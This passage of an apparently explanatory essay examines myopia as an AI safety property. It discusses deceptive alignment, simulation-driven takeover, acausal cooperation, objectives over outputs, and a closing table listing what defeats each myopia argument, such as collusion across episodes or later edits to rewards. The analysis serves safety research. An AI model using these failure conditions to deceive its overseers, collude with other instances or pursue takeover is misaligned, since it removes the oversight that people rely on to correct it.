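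A commenter pointed out that certainty isn't enough either, because an agent can be certain that it is in a simulation. Carlsmith describes a myopic AI that could help with a takeover because it thinks it is in a simulation set up to reward takeovers, even though its believed horizon and valued horizon are both short. He considers the scenario highly speculative, since it requires controversial assumptions about how these AIs reason and requires the AI to reach very specific conclusions about who is simulating it.

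The commenter suggested that excluding such cases would require an agent to believe that humans created it and that nobody had arranged those humans, apart from the usual way in which parents have children and governments build institutions. The commenter doubted that anyone could yet shape an AI's beliefs that precisely, and expected that making agents follow dumb decision theory would be about as hard as aligning them.

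Xu and Hubinger also suggest planning with only the most probable model of the world, as Boxed Myopic AI does. A commenter replied that this helps only agents that think they might be in a simulation but probably aren't. With beliefs about episodes, too, the effect depends on which case the agent thinks more likely, and it can make the agent act on a shorter or a longer horizon. An agent that gives a 30% probability to the next round belonging to its episode refrains from pressing Xu and Hubinger's button, where the threshold was 10%. If it considers only the most probable case, it ignores that possibility and presses. But an agent at 60% would treat the longer episode as certain, and would refrain even at a threshold of 80%, where it would otherwise have pressed.

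Another objection is to relying on this kind of limitation at all. One reader felt a sense of doom about controlling AIs that were more capable than people in many ways by keeping them dumb in others. The reader compared this to crocodile wrestlers holding the jaws shut, which works because the muscles that open them are weak. Someone suggested in reply that such agents wouldn't be dumb in any absolute sense, and might think that agents who make acausal trades are giving up reward for nothing, but conceded that agents willing to make such trades would get more reward in the decision problems that actually arise.

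### Objectives that ignore consequences

If a system didn't choose its outputs for their consequences, we wouldn't need to control what it believes about the length of its episode. This was the appeal of Hubinger's request for an objective over outputs. He told Demski that an objective about the state of the world turns too easily into ordinary long-range planning. An objective about the agent's own experience could lead it to gather resources and run simulations of itself having that experience. An agent that doesn't consider how its output affects the world might avoid both problems.

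Another commenter added that "output" should mean the mathematical object that the agent's code defines, not the memory cells that store it. An agent that cared about the contents of particular memory cells would again have an objective about part of the world, and might have a reason to protect those cells.

A formula shows why Demski worried that the restriction to outputs might not exclude anything. For any goal U about the world, one can define a score for each output a:

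$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,]$$

V is a function of the output, and an agent that maximises V makes the same choices as an agent that pursues U. *Open Problems with Myopia* acknowledges the related problem that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic never guarantees that it is safe.

Hubinger considered requiring V to be simple before he settled on excluding consequences. One way to make that exclusion precise is to ask whether the agent's score for an action changes when its beliefs about the consequences change. An episode-reward seeker at the button scores pressing at 1 − 10p, where p is the probability it assigns to the next round being part of its episode. An agent that imitates a human scores pressing by how likely the human would be to press, so its own p has no effect. Researchers could test for this difference by changing a model's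 beliefs about the consequences of its outputs and checking whether its choices change.

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a myopic imitator as its main example of a system with desirable safety properties. Such an agent would never imitate badly now to make its later work easier, for instance by giving a human a simple plan so that the human's later actions would be easier to imitate. Its safety, if any, depends on the human it copies and on how accurately it copies them. An imitator that watched someone buy paperclips might conclude that humans acquire paperclips, and then convert the universe into them. An accurate imitator would also copy the human's foresight, so if the human would leave the button unpressed to spare the next agent, the imitator would too.

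Hubinger also accepted that an agent with an objective over outputs could still make self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose people trust a system that predicts whether a bank will fail. A prediction of failure could cause a run on the bank, and a prediction of survival could prevent one, so either prediction might come true. Hubinger wasn't very concerned about this as long as the system wasn't choosing between the prophecies for some hidden purpose. That condition assumes the system isn't already deceptively aligned, but the objective was supposed to prevent deceptive alignment.

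Nobody has shown how to train a system to have such an objective. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* said that encouraging myopia by rewarding behaviour would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, at least without a better understanding of what training tends to produce. The commenter thought developers would probably have to examine the model's internal workings, and would first need a better account of what makes an agent myopic.

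### Which horizon each argument needs

The table includes MONA's argument, which is the only one here that needs a short training horizon.

| Argument | What it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training won't reinforce the early steps of a multi-step hack (MONA) | A short training horizon | Approval that depends on outcomes, or selecting among finished agents by their final scores |
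| A myopic system has no reason to be deceptively aligned | A valued horizon that ends before the next update; for an episode-reward seeker, a short believed horizon too | A long-term goal, an episode that the system thinks spans updates, or reasoning that makes it cooperate with its past or future selves |
| An honest offer of reward will expose an episode-reward seeker | A short believed horizon, and trust in the offer | An open horizon that makes waiting worth more than the offer |
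| An episode-reward seeker has too little time to take over | Near-certainty that the episode is short, no long-term goals, and reward that nobody can change later | A small probability of a long episode, later edits to rewards, or collusion across episodes |
| A system that seeks only the return on its current action can't take over | A goal limited to that action | Cheap cooperation between actions, or goals that change during deployment |
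| An agent that plans N steps ahead won't invest in distant gains (Holtman) | A short believed horizon, set by the planning software | A series of small investments that each pay off within N steps |
| A boxed agent has no use for power outside its room (Cohen and colleagues) | Goals limited to the current episode, and a belief that its rewards are final when the door opens | A model of the world in which outside events can change those rewards |
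| An agent with an objective over outputs won't plan for later reward (Hubinger) | No particular horizon, if the agent really ignores consequences | A score that depends on expected consequences, or imitation of a human who plans ahead |
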